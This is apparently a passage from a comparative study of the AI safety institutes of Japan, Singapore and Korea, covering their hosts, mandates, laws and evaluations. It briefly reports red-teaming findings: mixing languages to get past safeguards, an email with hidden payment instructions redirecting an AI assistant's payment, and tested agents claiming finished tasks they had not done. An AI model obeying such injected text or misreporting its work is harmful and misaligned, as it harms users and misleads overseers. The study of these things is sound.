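At the end of 2025, the government and the ruling party pressed for changes to the institute. Japan's AI Act, which parliament passed in May and came fully into force in September, required the government to write a basic plan for AI. The first plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December, called for drastically strengthening the institute. Four days earlier, Takaichi had told ministers to do the same and to gather people for it from every ministry, universities and industry. The ruling party's subcommittee wanted AI developers around the world to entrust the institute with evaluating their models before release.

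In its April plan, the Cabinet Office turned these demands into four activities for the institute: making yardsticks for AI, acquiring the ability to evaluate AI itself, collecting and analysing information, and leading international cooperation. The institute had already been making yardsticks for two years, so the main change was the evaluation work. AISI Japan likewise explained in slides for a government working group that its work so far had mostly been making the yardstick, and that from 2026 it would have to use it.

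Under the Cabinet Office's plan, the institute would first build an environment for testing AI systems, with help from IPA and the other partners, and then use it to evaluate advanced models for dangerous uses, including deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with making chemical or biological weapons. The institute would also collect reports of AI incidents and share them with the cybersecurity office, the defence ministry and others. Finally, it would give technical support to investigations under Article 16 of the AI Act, which allows the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to advise the companies responsible.

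The Cabinet Office presented this as a Japanese combination of three foreign models. In its scheme, Britain and the United States build the ability to evaluate AI inside the government, the European Union relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and Korea work through open-source software and the research community. Japan would develop benchmarks with industry and use them in its own evaluations. The scheme simplifies the foreign institutes considerably, but it suggests that by 2026 officials were comparing several models and choosing among their features.

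The secretariat's team structure changed soon afterwards. In March 2026 it had six teams, one more than in late 2024, for strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and the use of AI in business. Most wrote guides, carried out surveys or coordinated with other bodies, and only the technology team's listed tasks included technical checks. The July slides instead show three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification.

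The new names match the new mandate closely, since two of the three groups now have testing in their titles, but they are limited evidence of what the staff do. AISI Japan did not list the groups' tasks or say which of them had taken over the work on standards and security, and a secretariat can easily rename its teams without changing their work. Published evaluations of particular models would be much better evidence of a change.

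The cabinet adopted a revised basic plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. Cybersecurity was the main reason for the quick revision. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to find weaknesses in computer systems alarmed the government. According to the newspaper Asia Today, a draft of the revised plan put the institute at the centre of the response. The institute would assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and seek access to the latest ones through developers and foreign governments, and the government would use the results to press makers of IT products to repair their software. The final plan called for work with foreign agencies and AI companies to "significantly strengthen" the institute's capabilities, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

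A plan of this kind commits ministries to a direction, but neither it nor the AI Act gives the institute power over companies. The law firm One Asia Lawyers noted in *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026) that only one of the Act's 28 articles is really addressed to businesses and that none carries a penalty. But the revised plan promised to keep the Act under constant and active review.

### The proposal to write the institute into law

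A Cabinet Office working group reviewing the AI Act first met on 28 October 2026 and outlined its conclusions on 18 November. The outline listed five matters for legislation, as the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). Providers of the most capable AI services would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government would gain powers to recommend and then order corrections, with penalties for companies that disobeyed. The fifth item, an expanded role for the AI Safety Institute, was not in the draft that officials had shown the group a week earlier.

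The working group thought advice was no longer enough because some companies, which it did not name, had declined to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. It still opposed punishing companies directly for how they develop or use AI, and preferred penalties only for those that ignore an order or a request for information.

A government panel presented a draft of the reform on 27 November. Under the draft, the institute could carry out the technical side of investigations, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which drew on reports in Japanese and other media. The panel left open whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises. The government planned to hold a public consultation and submit a bill to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027.

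If parliament passes such a bill, the institute will have a statutory basis for the first time, although it may well remain an office in IPA. The government would hold the power to give orders, but companies would probably treat the institute differently if refusing to answer its technical questions could lead to an order and then a fine. So far they have had little to lose by ignoring it. The change would also make Murakami's position at Sompo, and the secondment of staff from private companies, harder to defend without clear rules on conflicts of interest. When the working group published its outline in November, it had not decided how far the institute's role should grow.

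## Singapore: a university research centre named as the institute

Singapore's government named an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its safety institute, whereas Japan had opened a new secretariat. The centre was then almost two years old and already had a director, researchers, a grant and a programme of its own.

### The centre before it had the title

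Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced the centre on 1 June 2022 at Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference. According to the conference's press release, *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022), the centre was to lead the country's research into "trust technologies", which are tools that make digital systems more private, secure, fair or accountable. Privacy-enhancing technologies, for example, let people analyse data without exposing the personal details in it. Two banks might use them to look for fraud patterns across both sets of accounts without showing each other their customers' names.

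NTU hosts the centre with a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funder of science. The centre's tasks were to support research at Singapore's universities and institutes, help companies turn the results into products, run a "sandbox" where businesses could try the technologies, and train 100 specialists. Its executive director, Professor Lam Kwok Yan, dates the launch to 1 November 2022 in his welcome message on the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page, so the centre probably started work some months after the minister announced it.

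The Digital Trust Centre divides its research into four fields. Trusted analysis covers drawing conclusions from sensitive data, and trusted compute covers the reliability of calculations spread over many machines. Trusted identity covers ways to prove that a person or digital asset is genuine. Trusted accreditation covers methods of judging whether a digital product is trustworthy, including whether an AI system treats people fairly.

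Of the centre's four fields, trusted accreditation is the closest to the work of a safety institute, and it was part of the plan from the start. Biometric Update's *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center* quoted Teo in June 2022 as saying that the centre would work on "algorithms that evaluate the trustworthiness of systems". But the centre's overall aim was commercial, as it was meant to strengthen Singapore's reputation as a place where companies could safely do digital business.

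The centre also took part in international cooperation from its first day. IMDA signed an agreement with a Montreal centre that supports the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on the responsible use of AI. The two sides wanted to show how companies in different countries could combine data without breaking privacy rules. IMDA signed for Singapore and the Digital Trust Centre was to do the work, which is much the same arrangement Singapore has used for its safety institute.

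### AI Verify

Most of Singapore's practical experience of testing AI lay outside the centre. IMDA and the country's data protection commission had developed AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, and launched it before Teo announced the centre in June 2022. A company runs the tests on its own AI system and can show the results to customers. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes this as an objective and verifiable way for owners of AI systems to demonstrate responsible use.

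Teo (2024), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of X0PA.ai, a Singaporean start-up that uses AI Verify to check its recruitment software for bias. Such a check compares how the software treats different groups. If a hypothetical program shortlisted 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 equally qualified women, the check would show the gap before an employer relied on the program.

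This approach suits software that sorts or scores people. It works less well for a chatbot, which can give an endless variety of answers, few of them simply right or wrong. Lee Wan Sie, the official in charge of IMDA's AI governance work, gave a presentation on AI Verify to an international standards committee, and JTC 1 (2023), the committee's parent body, published her slides in December 2023. The slides proposed extending AI Verify to generative AI because the ability to evaluate models lay mostly with the companies and laboratories that built them. Rishi Sunak had made a similar complaint that October.

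According to the slides, the AI Verify Foundation, which brings companies together to develop the toolkit, had also gained more than 100 members in the five months to 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Singapore was therefore testing AI through a public agency well before Britain suggested that other governments should build the capacity to do so. If Singapore copied anything from Britain, it was probably the institute's name and its focus on the most advanced models.

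### The designation of 22 May 2024

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was to join the leaders' session of the Seoul summit by video on 21 May, and Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, attended in person, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024). IMDA published the designation in a factsheet the next day. The Digital Trust Centre's own notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), is a single sentence crediting IMDA with the designation. Singapore must have decided and told other governments earlier, because the British government was already counting it among the countries with an institute on 21 May.

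The centre's new duties, as IMDA lists them, were to work on gaps in the global science of AI safety, bring Singapore's researchers together, collaborate with foreign institutes, and supply scientific advice for the country's AI governance. Its research would cover four areas:

- methods of testing and evaluating AI models;
- safe practices in designing, developing and deploying models;
- "content assurance", which means reducing the risks of material that AI generates;
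- governance and policy.

Much of this was familiar. Testing methods were close to the centre's existing work on trusted accreditation and to AI Verify. Content assurance was not new to Singapore either, as the country was building up a separate Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, whose researchers had prototypes for detecting deepfake videos. IMDA had published a governance framework for AI in 2019. Safe model design was probably the newest area, at least for a centre that had spent its first two years mainly on privacy and identity.

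IMDA's account of the designation mentions no law, governing board or new money. Teo told the conference on 31 May that the government was "strengthening" the centre, but did not say by how much. She ruled out a general AI law for the time being. She argued that existing laws covered some of the harms and that the government could amend other laws. For instance, it had made it a crime to threaten people with the release of intimate images, real or fake. She compared AI to early cars, which went on sale before anyone understood all their risks or knew how to reduce them. Research would later give lawmakers better evidence.

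Teo sorted Singapore's instruments for governing AI into laws, research, and practical guidance and tools. She discussed the centre and its new title under research, and AI Verify under practical tools. In her scheme, the safety institute was therefore a research body, while the testing programmes that companies used belonged to IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation. Britain and the United States had put evaluation at the core of their institutes, whereas Singapore gave the title to a different organisation from the ones responsible for its public testing programme.

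### IMDA's testing programmes after the designation

In the same speech, nine days after the designation, Teo launched Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that extended AI Verify to generative AI. It combines benchmarks with automated red teaming, in which software generates the attacks. It tests both large language models and products that companies build with them. IMDA's BizTech Group developed it, according to IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026), and the AI Verify Foundation released it as a trial version.

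IMDA's article describes two uses of Moonshot. In a project with the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Amazon Web Services, tests with it showed that an AI tutor would answer questions outside its subject, such as a mathematics tutor answering a science question. The National University of Singapore and the software company ELGO AI used it to examine a system that assesses the risks of student activities. Both projects checked ordinary products and had little to do with the dangers that the British institute was set up to study, such as help with biological weapons.

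IMDA and the foundation added the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It paired specialist testing firms with companies that were already using generative AI, to find out what good testing looks like in practice. According to PR Newswire, IMDA also drafted a "Starter Kit" that takes a company through tests for four common problems: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to prompts written to mislead the system.

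The programme closest to a safety institute's work was the red-teaming challenge that IMDA ran in November 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI. More than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to make four language models produce cultural stereotypes, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), a release from Teo's ministry, by then called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The models were Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages. Participants worked in English and other languages so that IMDA could compare the results. IMDA planned to use the data to build benchmarks and automate later tests.

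Testing across languages and cultures makes sense for Singapore. Developers train most models largely on English text, and safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. In IMDA's article, Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the National University of Singapore's AI institute, says users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by mixing two languages in one prompt. Lam adds that a request to criticise the monarchy is normal in one society and offensive in another. He recommends first testing whether answers are culturally acceptable, in a language the testers know well, and then testing the model in other languages. Testers who do both at once cannot tell whether a bad answer comes from problems with language or with culture.

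The exercise had more than 50 participants, a small number for so many cultures, and what counts as a stereotype is partly a matter of judgement. It still has some value because few testers elsewhere were doing this work. A second challenge, in 2026, drew people from 14 countries and looked at whether AI applications leak private data. The applications behaved inconsistently and protected data less well in some languages than they should, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a page that summarises several of its reports.

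By 2026 the institute's website listed the red-teaming challenges among the work that "we have conducted". IMDA organised the 2024 challenge, so this is true only if "we" includes IMDA. The government had named only the Digital Trust Centre as the institute.

### Who speaks for the institute

The institute's website, which is separate from the centre's, has gradually become clearer about this. A May 2025 copy lists the institute's work in four areas: policy, engineering tools, testing and research. Under tools, the institute wrote that it was improving AI Verify and Moonshot "to support AISI needs", so IMDA's toolkits were already part of its work. In July 2025 the homepage named the Digital Trust Centre, "in partnership with" IMDA, as the body driving Singapore's efforts. According to the page, the institute would develop policies and form international partnerships, but there was no explanation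 of which partner would do which.

By August 2026, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* described IMDA as "the overall government agency" for the institute, responsible for basic policy and for dealing with foreign institutes and governments. These are two of the tasks that foreign governments notice most, but a reader in 2025 could have taken IMDA for a helpful partner. IMDA also shared the technical work with the centre, which remained the designated institute and led research.

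The new wording may only describe how the two bodies already worked. Lee Wan Sie, who had presented AI Verify to the standards committee in 2023, was already the institute's head for policy in May 2025, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Lee Wan Sie*, a conference biography. Her job includes setting "the direction and priorities" for Singapore's research and engineering in AI safety and forming partnerships abroad, according to OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*. She does this as an IMDA official and is also executive director of the AI Verify Foundation. Someone outside the university therefore has a say over the institute's policy, its research priorities and the main body that promotes its testing tools.

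Agreements follow the same pattern. Teo signed the one with Britain in November 2024, and her ministry's most senior official signed the one with the European Union. In June 2026, Microsoft agreed to cooperate with IMDA on AI safety, TechNode Global reported. Microsoft and IMDA planned joint research on AI agents and on evaluation. They also planned to work with the institute on rules for giving governments and infrastructure operators access to the most advanced models, for purposes such as safety testing. The announcement lists IMDA and the institute as separate participants, although IMDA is part of the institute according to the website.

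Other official texts are also inconsistent. IMDA's 2026 article describes the Digital Trust Centre as working on trust technologies and the institute as developing policy and driving technical work, as if they were two organisations. The centre writes that it "houses" the institute, but has also listed it as a supporting partner of one of the centre's own events, on NTU's *Supporting Partners* page. A reader could reasonably conclude that the university had founded a new unit, though none of these pages mentions a founding act, a separate office or separate staff.

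This looseness probably does little harm in Singapore, where the few officials and professors involved know one another's roles, but it is more awkward for outsiders who want to know who is responsible for a finding. A developer that disputed one of the institute's published evaluations might complain to a university, which can defend the work as research, or to an agency that licenses telecoms and media companies. The developer would probably be more careful in dealing with the agency.

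### A label, a task or an institution

In their October 2024 overview, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether Singapore's centre had become a body similar to the British, American and Japanese institutes. They listed its only activity as "research", while crediting the other three with evaluations. They called its current funding unclear and its model "potentially similar" to the first wave. Their caution was sensible, because the centre had been designated five months earlier and little had appeared beyond the factsheet and some speeches.

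Later publications partly answer their question, and the institute's work is now hard to describe as research alone. The institute runs tests, including several with its counterparts abroad, and these now cover AI agents as well as chatbots. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and the habit of letting machines think for us. In 2025 and 2026, Singapore brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The institute published the results of the second meeting as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which covers in detail how to manage risks from autonomous agents.

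Singapore's institute also differs from the first wave in other ways. The Digital Trust Centre is technical and has no regulatory powers, but it belongs to a university and devotes much of its effort to privacy and identity. IMDA is part of government, but it is a regulator. Neither body has all the features that Araujo and colleagues found in the first wave. Together they have the expertise and official standing, but also a regulator's powers in other fields, which the first-wave institutes lacked.

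It is harder to establish whether the title changed the centre itself, but the evidence points mostly to continuity. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page on the institute lists six research projects, three at NTU, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. A column headed "Relevant work to AISI" links each project to the institute's work. Some links are natural, such as the one between red teaming and a project on detecting and reducing harmful output from image generators. Others are strained, such as "Enhance LLM", the relevance given for a project on verifiable computation, which is a way to check that an untrusted computer has done a calculation correctly. The table looks like an attempt to fit existing projects to a new heading, though the centre does not say when the projects began.

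The same page matches the old fields of trust technology to goals for AI safety, pairing trusted analysis with privacy, for example, and trusted compute with security and reliability. The goals follow, almost word for word, the characteristics of trustworthy AI in the risk management framework that NIST published in January 2023. The centre's "explainable and interoperable" is probably a miscopying of NIST's "explainable and interpretable". NIST's framework is older than the American institute, so the borrowing is weak evidence that Singapore was imitating that institute.

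The page does include newer topics. Researchers were to use one language model to attack another, find ways to trace harmful images or text back to whoever made them, and build a framework for automated safety testing. These are a reasonable response to the new duties, but the centre also kept its earlier work. In November 2026 its homepage still listed the aims of 2022, including the 100 specialists. It also featured a joint laboratory with Mastercard and another, on privacy-enhancing technologies, with the payments company Ant International. Lam was still executive director in March 2026, and his welcome message is entirely about trust technologies. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the centre has added a layer of work but has not been converted to a new purpose.

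Singapore's case met the definition of designation when it was announced, because an existing university centre received a new label and some new duties, and nobody founded an organisation. The label now covers a partnership between the centre and IMDA, another older body, which leads on policy and foreign relations but does not hold the formal title. The partnership is still not a new institution, but it makes the choice of host less informative. Someone who studied only the university centre would miss most of the government's AI testing and the officials who set its direction.

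The title also seems to have contributed little to that testing. IMDA had planned to extend AI Verify to generative AI by December 2023, and it would very likely have released Moonshot even if the centre had not become an institute. The title is more likely to have made the joint tests with foreign institutes possible.

Lam describes the centre's S$50 million grant as an investment over five years. It started on 1 October 2022, so it should run out in autumn 2027. In November 2026 the centre still listed it as its only funding from the two agencies and mentioned no successor. Kankanhalli credits IMDA with securing long-term support for AI safety research in Singapore but gives no figure. A new grant that set money aside for the institute would be the first public sign that the title had brought the centre dedicated funding.

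## Korea: a new institute under the research body ETRI

Korea founded a new institute with its own name, director and offices, but made it legally part of ETRI. The government chose ETRI as the host in May 2024, six months before the institute opened, and settled the remaining details later.

### How the government came to choose ETRI

The institute grew out of the "AI Semiconductor Initiative", which President Yoon Suk-yeol's government presented in April 2024. The initiative set out nine tasks meant to lift Korea into the world's top three in AI, and safety was one of its themes. On 21 May, in his opening remarks to the Seoul summit, Yoon first announced that Korea would set up an institute to join a global network.

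In Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, an official in the presidential office said the government wanted to open the institute within the year but was "currently discussing where and how to set it up" and still had to find the money. The official said it would be a national research institution and would work with the reliability centres that SK, Samsung and Naver had started, and with similar groups at universities.

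The next day, after the summit's ministerial session, science minister Lee Jong-ho told reporters that the government planned to open the institute at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). He spoke of public anxiety about AI, cooperation between institutes and watermarks for AI-generated content, but the article does not quote him on why the government chose ETRI.

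A government can hardly compare several possible hosts in a day, so the science ministry had probably already chosen ETRI, or at least preferred it, while the presidential office still treated the question as open. The ministry oversees ETRI and could give it a new task without persuading another ministry, which may largely explain the choice. Other candidates included KRISS, the national measurement institute, which resembles NIST more closely than ETRI does, and TTA, a telecoms standards body that tests software and later helped the safety institute with its first evaluation. The government does not seem to have explained publicly why it preferred ETRI.

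ETRI, which turned 50 in 2026, has its headquarters in Daejeon, in central Korea. It made its name in telecommunications. In ZDNet Korea's *배 부총리 "ETRI 미래 AGI 연구한다면, 더 높은 목표 설정해야"* (2026), Ryu Je-myung, a vice-minister of science, credited it with making Korea a telecoms power through a digital telephone exchange in the 1980s and CDMA mobile technology in the 1990s. It now also works on AI, robots, cybersecurity and next-generation mobile networks. ETRI develops technology, whereas IPA, the Japanese host, mainly advises, trains and sets up shared infrastructure.

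The science ministry presented the plan on 18 October to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, whose 25 members include the prime minister and several other ministers. By then officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, and a preparatory committee had worked out the Korean institute's functions, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. It would have three divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology. The ministry wanted it to become "a global AI safety hub representing the Asia-Pacific region", and one of its three goals was to help Korean AI companies make their products safe.

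### What the institute has of its own

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul and far from ETRI's headquarters. The government chose its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, from outside ETRI. Kim was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024), and had attended the international network's first meeting in San Francisco the week before the opening.

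On the institute's first day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to form an AI safety consortium with the institute as its hub. They included Naver, KT, Kakao, Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists their planned joint work as developing and trying out safety frameworks, studying how Korea should respond to international rules, and technical cooperation. The consortium closely matches what the presidential official had described in May. It includes companies whose models the institute would later have to test.

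In law, however, the institute is a *buseol* (attached institute) with no legal personality apart from ETRI. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page seeks specialists in red teaming and jailbreaks and people with experience of nuclear systems or healthcare, among others, but sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. ETRI also supplied the first staff, which gave the institute a quick start. On the day it opened, though, Asia Economy reported a staff shortage as one of the limitations of placing it within ETRI.

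The institute looks more independent than Singapore's Digital Trust Centre because it has a new director from outside and an office in another city. However, it does not control its own hiring, which later became the main complaint of those who wanted to change its status.

### A supporting role

On the opening day, Kim told reporters, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency." The institute would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that might otherwise hold them back in foreign markets. He had already talked to European officials in San Francisco about exempting Korean firms from some European requirements if they complied with Korean law.

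He took the same position two years later, telling the journalist Kim Dong-won (2026) in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* that the institute neither licenses AI products nor stops their release. It assesses risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release a product or restrict some of its functions. He also wanted foreign governments to accept Korean test results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each country.

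The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has good reason to present itself this way. But the promise to help Korean companies sell abroad creates a conflict of interest, since a bad test result for a Korean model could hurt the company the institute is supposed to help. The institute avoided this problem for about a year and a half by publishing very little.

### The evaluations

The institute says it evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the kinds of test, but not the results, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). The main exception was Kakao's Kanana model, which the institute had tested with TTA in what it presented as Korea's first AI safety evaluation.

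ZDNet Korea cited unnamed people in the industry who thought the institute gave so little detail because fuller results would have exposed the gap between the big American companies' models and Korean ones. Those Korean models include some from a science ministry programme that backs home-grown foundation models, which are large general models that companies adapt to particular uses. These people were guessing at the institute's motives, but their suspicion is serious because the same ministry set up the institute.

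The institute began to be more open in June 2026, when it published a detailed report on a test it had run with its Singaporean counterpart earlier that year. The test examined whether AI agents leak data while doing ordinary office tasks. For example, an agent asked to send a colleague a customer's delivery date might attach the customer's whole file, disclosing private information even though nobody had attacked it or asked it to do anything wrong.

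The two institutes found that agents made errors of this kind even when they were good at the task. Some also claimed to have finished a job without using the tools it required, so a tester who relied on the agent's own account would record a success. The published version calls the models A, B and C, so readers cannot use it to choose between products. Kim promised to publish nearly everything about future evaluations unless the company objected, and said that the institute might still conceal some models' names. Companies can therefore block publication, and those with the worst results have the most reason to do so.

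The technical staff also test whether models can help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information or be prompted to ignore their safeguards. Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) put the number of technical staff at six in September 2026. When Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* visited the institute for a newspaper series, the tests covered Korean and foreign models and included the autonomous behaviour of agents.

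Testing agents is changing how the institute works. Testers learn little about what an agent will do from a fixed list of questions, so the institute's director wants them to watch an agent complete a whole task with several tools in a simulated environment. In cyber tests, testers used to give a model separate security puzzles. Now they need to follow it while it finds a weakness, gets into a system and reaches its target, and repeat the test many times, which takes much more computing power.

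Language is the institute's other speciality, as it is in Singapore. Kim says a good score abroad does not prove that a model is safe for Korean users. The institute has built its own Korean test data, which it plans to use with OpenAI to check models' safety and their tendency to invent facts.

It has also done more practical work. According to Kim, it took part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, put AI systems into use, and evaluated the safety of models in the ministry's foundation model programme. In February 2026 it ran a workshop in Seoul with RAND and MITRE, two American research organisations, for about 60 people from companies and government bodies. One speaker described how an attacker could send an e-mail with hidden payment instructions to someone who uses an AI assistant. When the assistant reads the e-mail, it may direct a payment to the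 wrong account, as ZDNet Korea's *[현장] "AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"* (2026) reported. On the second day, companies received individual advice, which fits the supporting role Kim had described.

### Agreements without guaranteed access

Three leading developers reached agreements with Korea in 2026, but the institute signed only one of them. The science ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April and with Anthropic on 18 June. The institute signed with OpenAI on 17 June at ETRI's Seoul office, according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화*. This agreement extended an earlier one between OpenAI and the ministry to cover safety.

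Under the OpenAI agreement, the two sides share methods for testing models in high-risk fields. The cooperation with Anthropic covers red teaming of agents, safety in Korean contexts and information about cyber threats. The agreements give the institute contacts that a university laboratory would probably struggle to get.

They did not solve the problem of access. In November 2026 Kim still called it a task for the future, since companies do not invite the institute to test a model just because it wants to. He thought Korea would need diplomacy and new rules, as well as better testing skills, to see models before their release.

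### The institute in the AI Basic Act

Korea is the only one of the three countries that has written its institute into a statute. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, as Asia Economy's *Not the End but the Beginning* reported. The Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The institute already had a director and an office when the Act passed, so the International Trade Administration, an American government agency, is more exact in writing of "legal grounds" for an institute. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces the Act as a law that "establishes" a safety institute, which is only loosely true.

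Article 12 of the Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, covers the institute. In the English contents list, the article is in Chapter II, with those on the president's AI council and an AI policy centre. Companies' duties, including those on transparency and safety, are in Chapter IV, and penalties are in Chapter VI. Lawmakers thus grouped the institute with the bodies that plan policy, which is weak evidence about its powers but consistent with the director's statements that it is not a regulator.

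*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, summarises the article as calling for the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" several bodies, including an institute that researches and analyses safety risks and cooperates with others. The minister could do any of these three things with an institute inside ETRI. The ministry already had one there, so it could keep that institute.

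Observers disagree about how much the law lets the institute do. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) describes it as a body that will "oversee" assessments of safety and trust, which sounds close to supervision. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, evidently thought the mandate too narrow. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposed amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems already in use by testing them in sensitive sectors, recording failures and publishing the results. ITIF proposed this because it doubted that the computing power used to train a model, one of the law's criteria, was a good guide to the risk.

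The difference had little practical effect in the Act's first year. The government announced a grace period of at least a year in which it would hold back from enforcing the rules on companies, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun's *'AI 기본법 제도개선 연구반' 출범* (2026). Even a strongly worded report from the institute would probably not have led to a penalty.

The Act did not change the institute's tie to ETRI, and ZDNet Korea still described it as attached to ETRI in June and September 2026. The Act did give the institute a statutory basis, which its American counterpart lacks, so a government that wanted to abolish it would have to account for Article 12. The law seems to protect the existence of an institute more than its present form, and a later minister might be able to move it to another host.

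### A tester inside a developer

ETRI develops AI itself, which raises doubt about placing a safety institute under it. In January 2026 it told ministers of plans to build a foundation model for robots, models for five specialised fields that handle several kinds of data, and an agent that improves itself through experience, as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Park Se-woong, who became its president in May, listed safe AGI and "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, among his priorities, according to Money Today's *ETRI·화학연 신임 원장, 공식 임기 시작* (2026). In November ETRI redefined its mission, and the first of its six new roles is to develop core AI technology that everyone trusts and uses, according to Kim Young-jun (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]*.

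A critic might worry about projects like one ETRI announced in a newsletter, a set of models including "Safe LLaVA" that can interpret both images and text. ETRI's researchers took three open-source models and added a component that recognises harmful content. They also wrote a new test, HoliSafe-Bench, with about 1,700 images and more than 4,000 questions and answers. On this test, two of their own models gave safe answers 93 and 97 per cent of the time. ETRI contrasted them with Korean models that had explained how to pick pockets when shown a photograph of a pickpocket.

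The ETRI researchers who built the models also wrote the test and announced the scores. They work in a separate section from the safety institute, and developers often publish comparisons like this. But people who write a test know which harms it covers and can prepare their models for them. If the safety institute used HoliSafe-Bench to compare Korean models, ETRI's would have an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

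The two roles are even closer in robotics. ETRI hopes the robot model it is developing will become established across the industry. It has also begun work on a scale that grades robots' intelligence from level 0 to level 4, and is drafting a code for developers that puts human safety first, according to Money Today's *AI 시대 '최종 병기'는 스스로 성장하는 로봇 지능…ETRI가 이끈다* (2026). If the institute tested robots under this code, it would be applying ETRI's rules to both ETRI's own product and its competitors' products.

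Those competitors have another reason for caution. In January, Ryu questioned ETRI's plans, doubting that a government-funded laboratory could keep pace with companies whose survival depended on the same technology. Such a company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an institute that belongs to ETRI. However, there is no public sign that any company has refused for this reason, and OpenAI signed its agreement on ETRI's premises.

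Defenders of the arrangement can answer that people who build AI know best how it fails. ETRI has a good claim to expertise in testing. ETRI researcher Jeon Jong-hong first proposed the international standard that gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and edited it with Stuart Reid, a British software testing specialist. The standard was published in November 2025 after more than five years of work, according to ETRI. It covers the quality of the training data and the model itself, and includes tests for bias, for inputs designed to deceive a model, and for "drift", the gradual loss of accuracy when conditions change after release. Jeon is also editing a red-teaming standard, due in December 2027.

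ETRI has relevant expertise, but this does not quite justify placing the institute there. Jeon works in ETRI's standards division, and the testing standard grew out of projects on AI in medical devices. Experience in organising tests of medical devices is some help in testing whether a chatbot could assist in making a chemical weapon, but that work also requires a chemist. Kim similarly argues that specialised companies should take on some evaluations, since a test for help with dangerous chemicals and a test for addictive effects on teenagers need different experts. ETRI cannot be expected to employ all of them. Japan's institute, moreover, gets help from national research bodies through a partnership agreement, without having to belong to them.

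ETRI's modest position as a developer has so far limited the conflict with its own interests. Bang Seung-chan, Park's predecessor, admitted to ministers that it would be hard for ETRI to get ahead in AI models, and thought it had better prospects in applying AI to industry. The science ministry has a larger conflict of interest because it oversees ETRI, backs the Korean foundation models and relies on the institute to evaluate them. If the institute found one of those models unsafe, it would embarrass the ministry far more than ETRI.

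### Proposals for change in late 2026

In November 2026, nearly two years after the institute opened, Kim was still director and the institute had kept its original name. It was taking on more duties, mainly to help people harmed by AI. With the ministry, it had just recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers in AI systems. It planned to check their reports, use them in its research and pass them to the companies concerned. It also hoped to open a website in early 2027 where anyone could report a harmful incident and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. This resembles the monitoring ITIF had recommended, although Article 12 had not been amended to provide for it.

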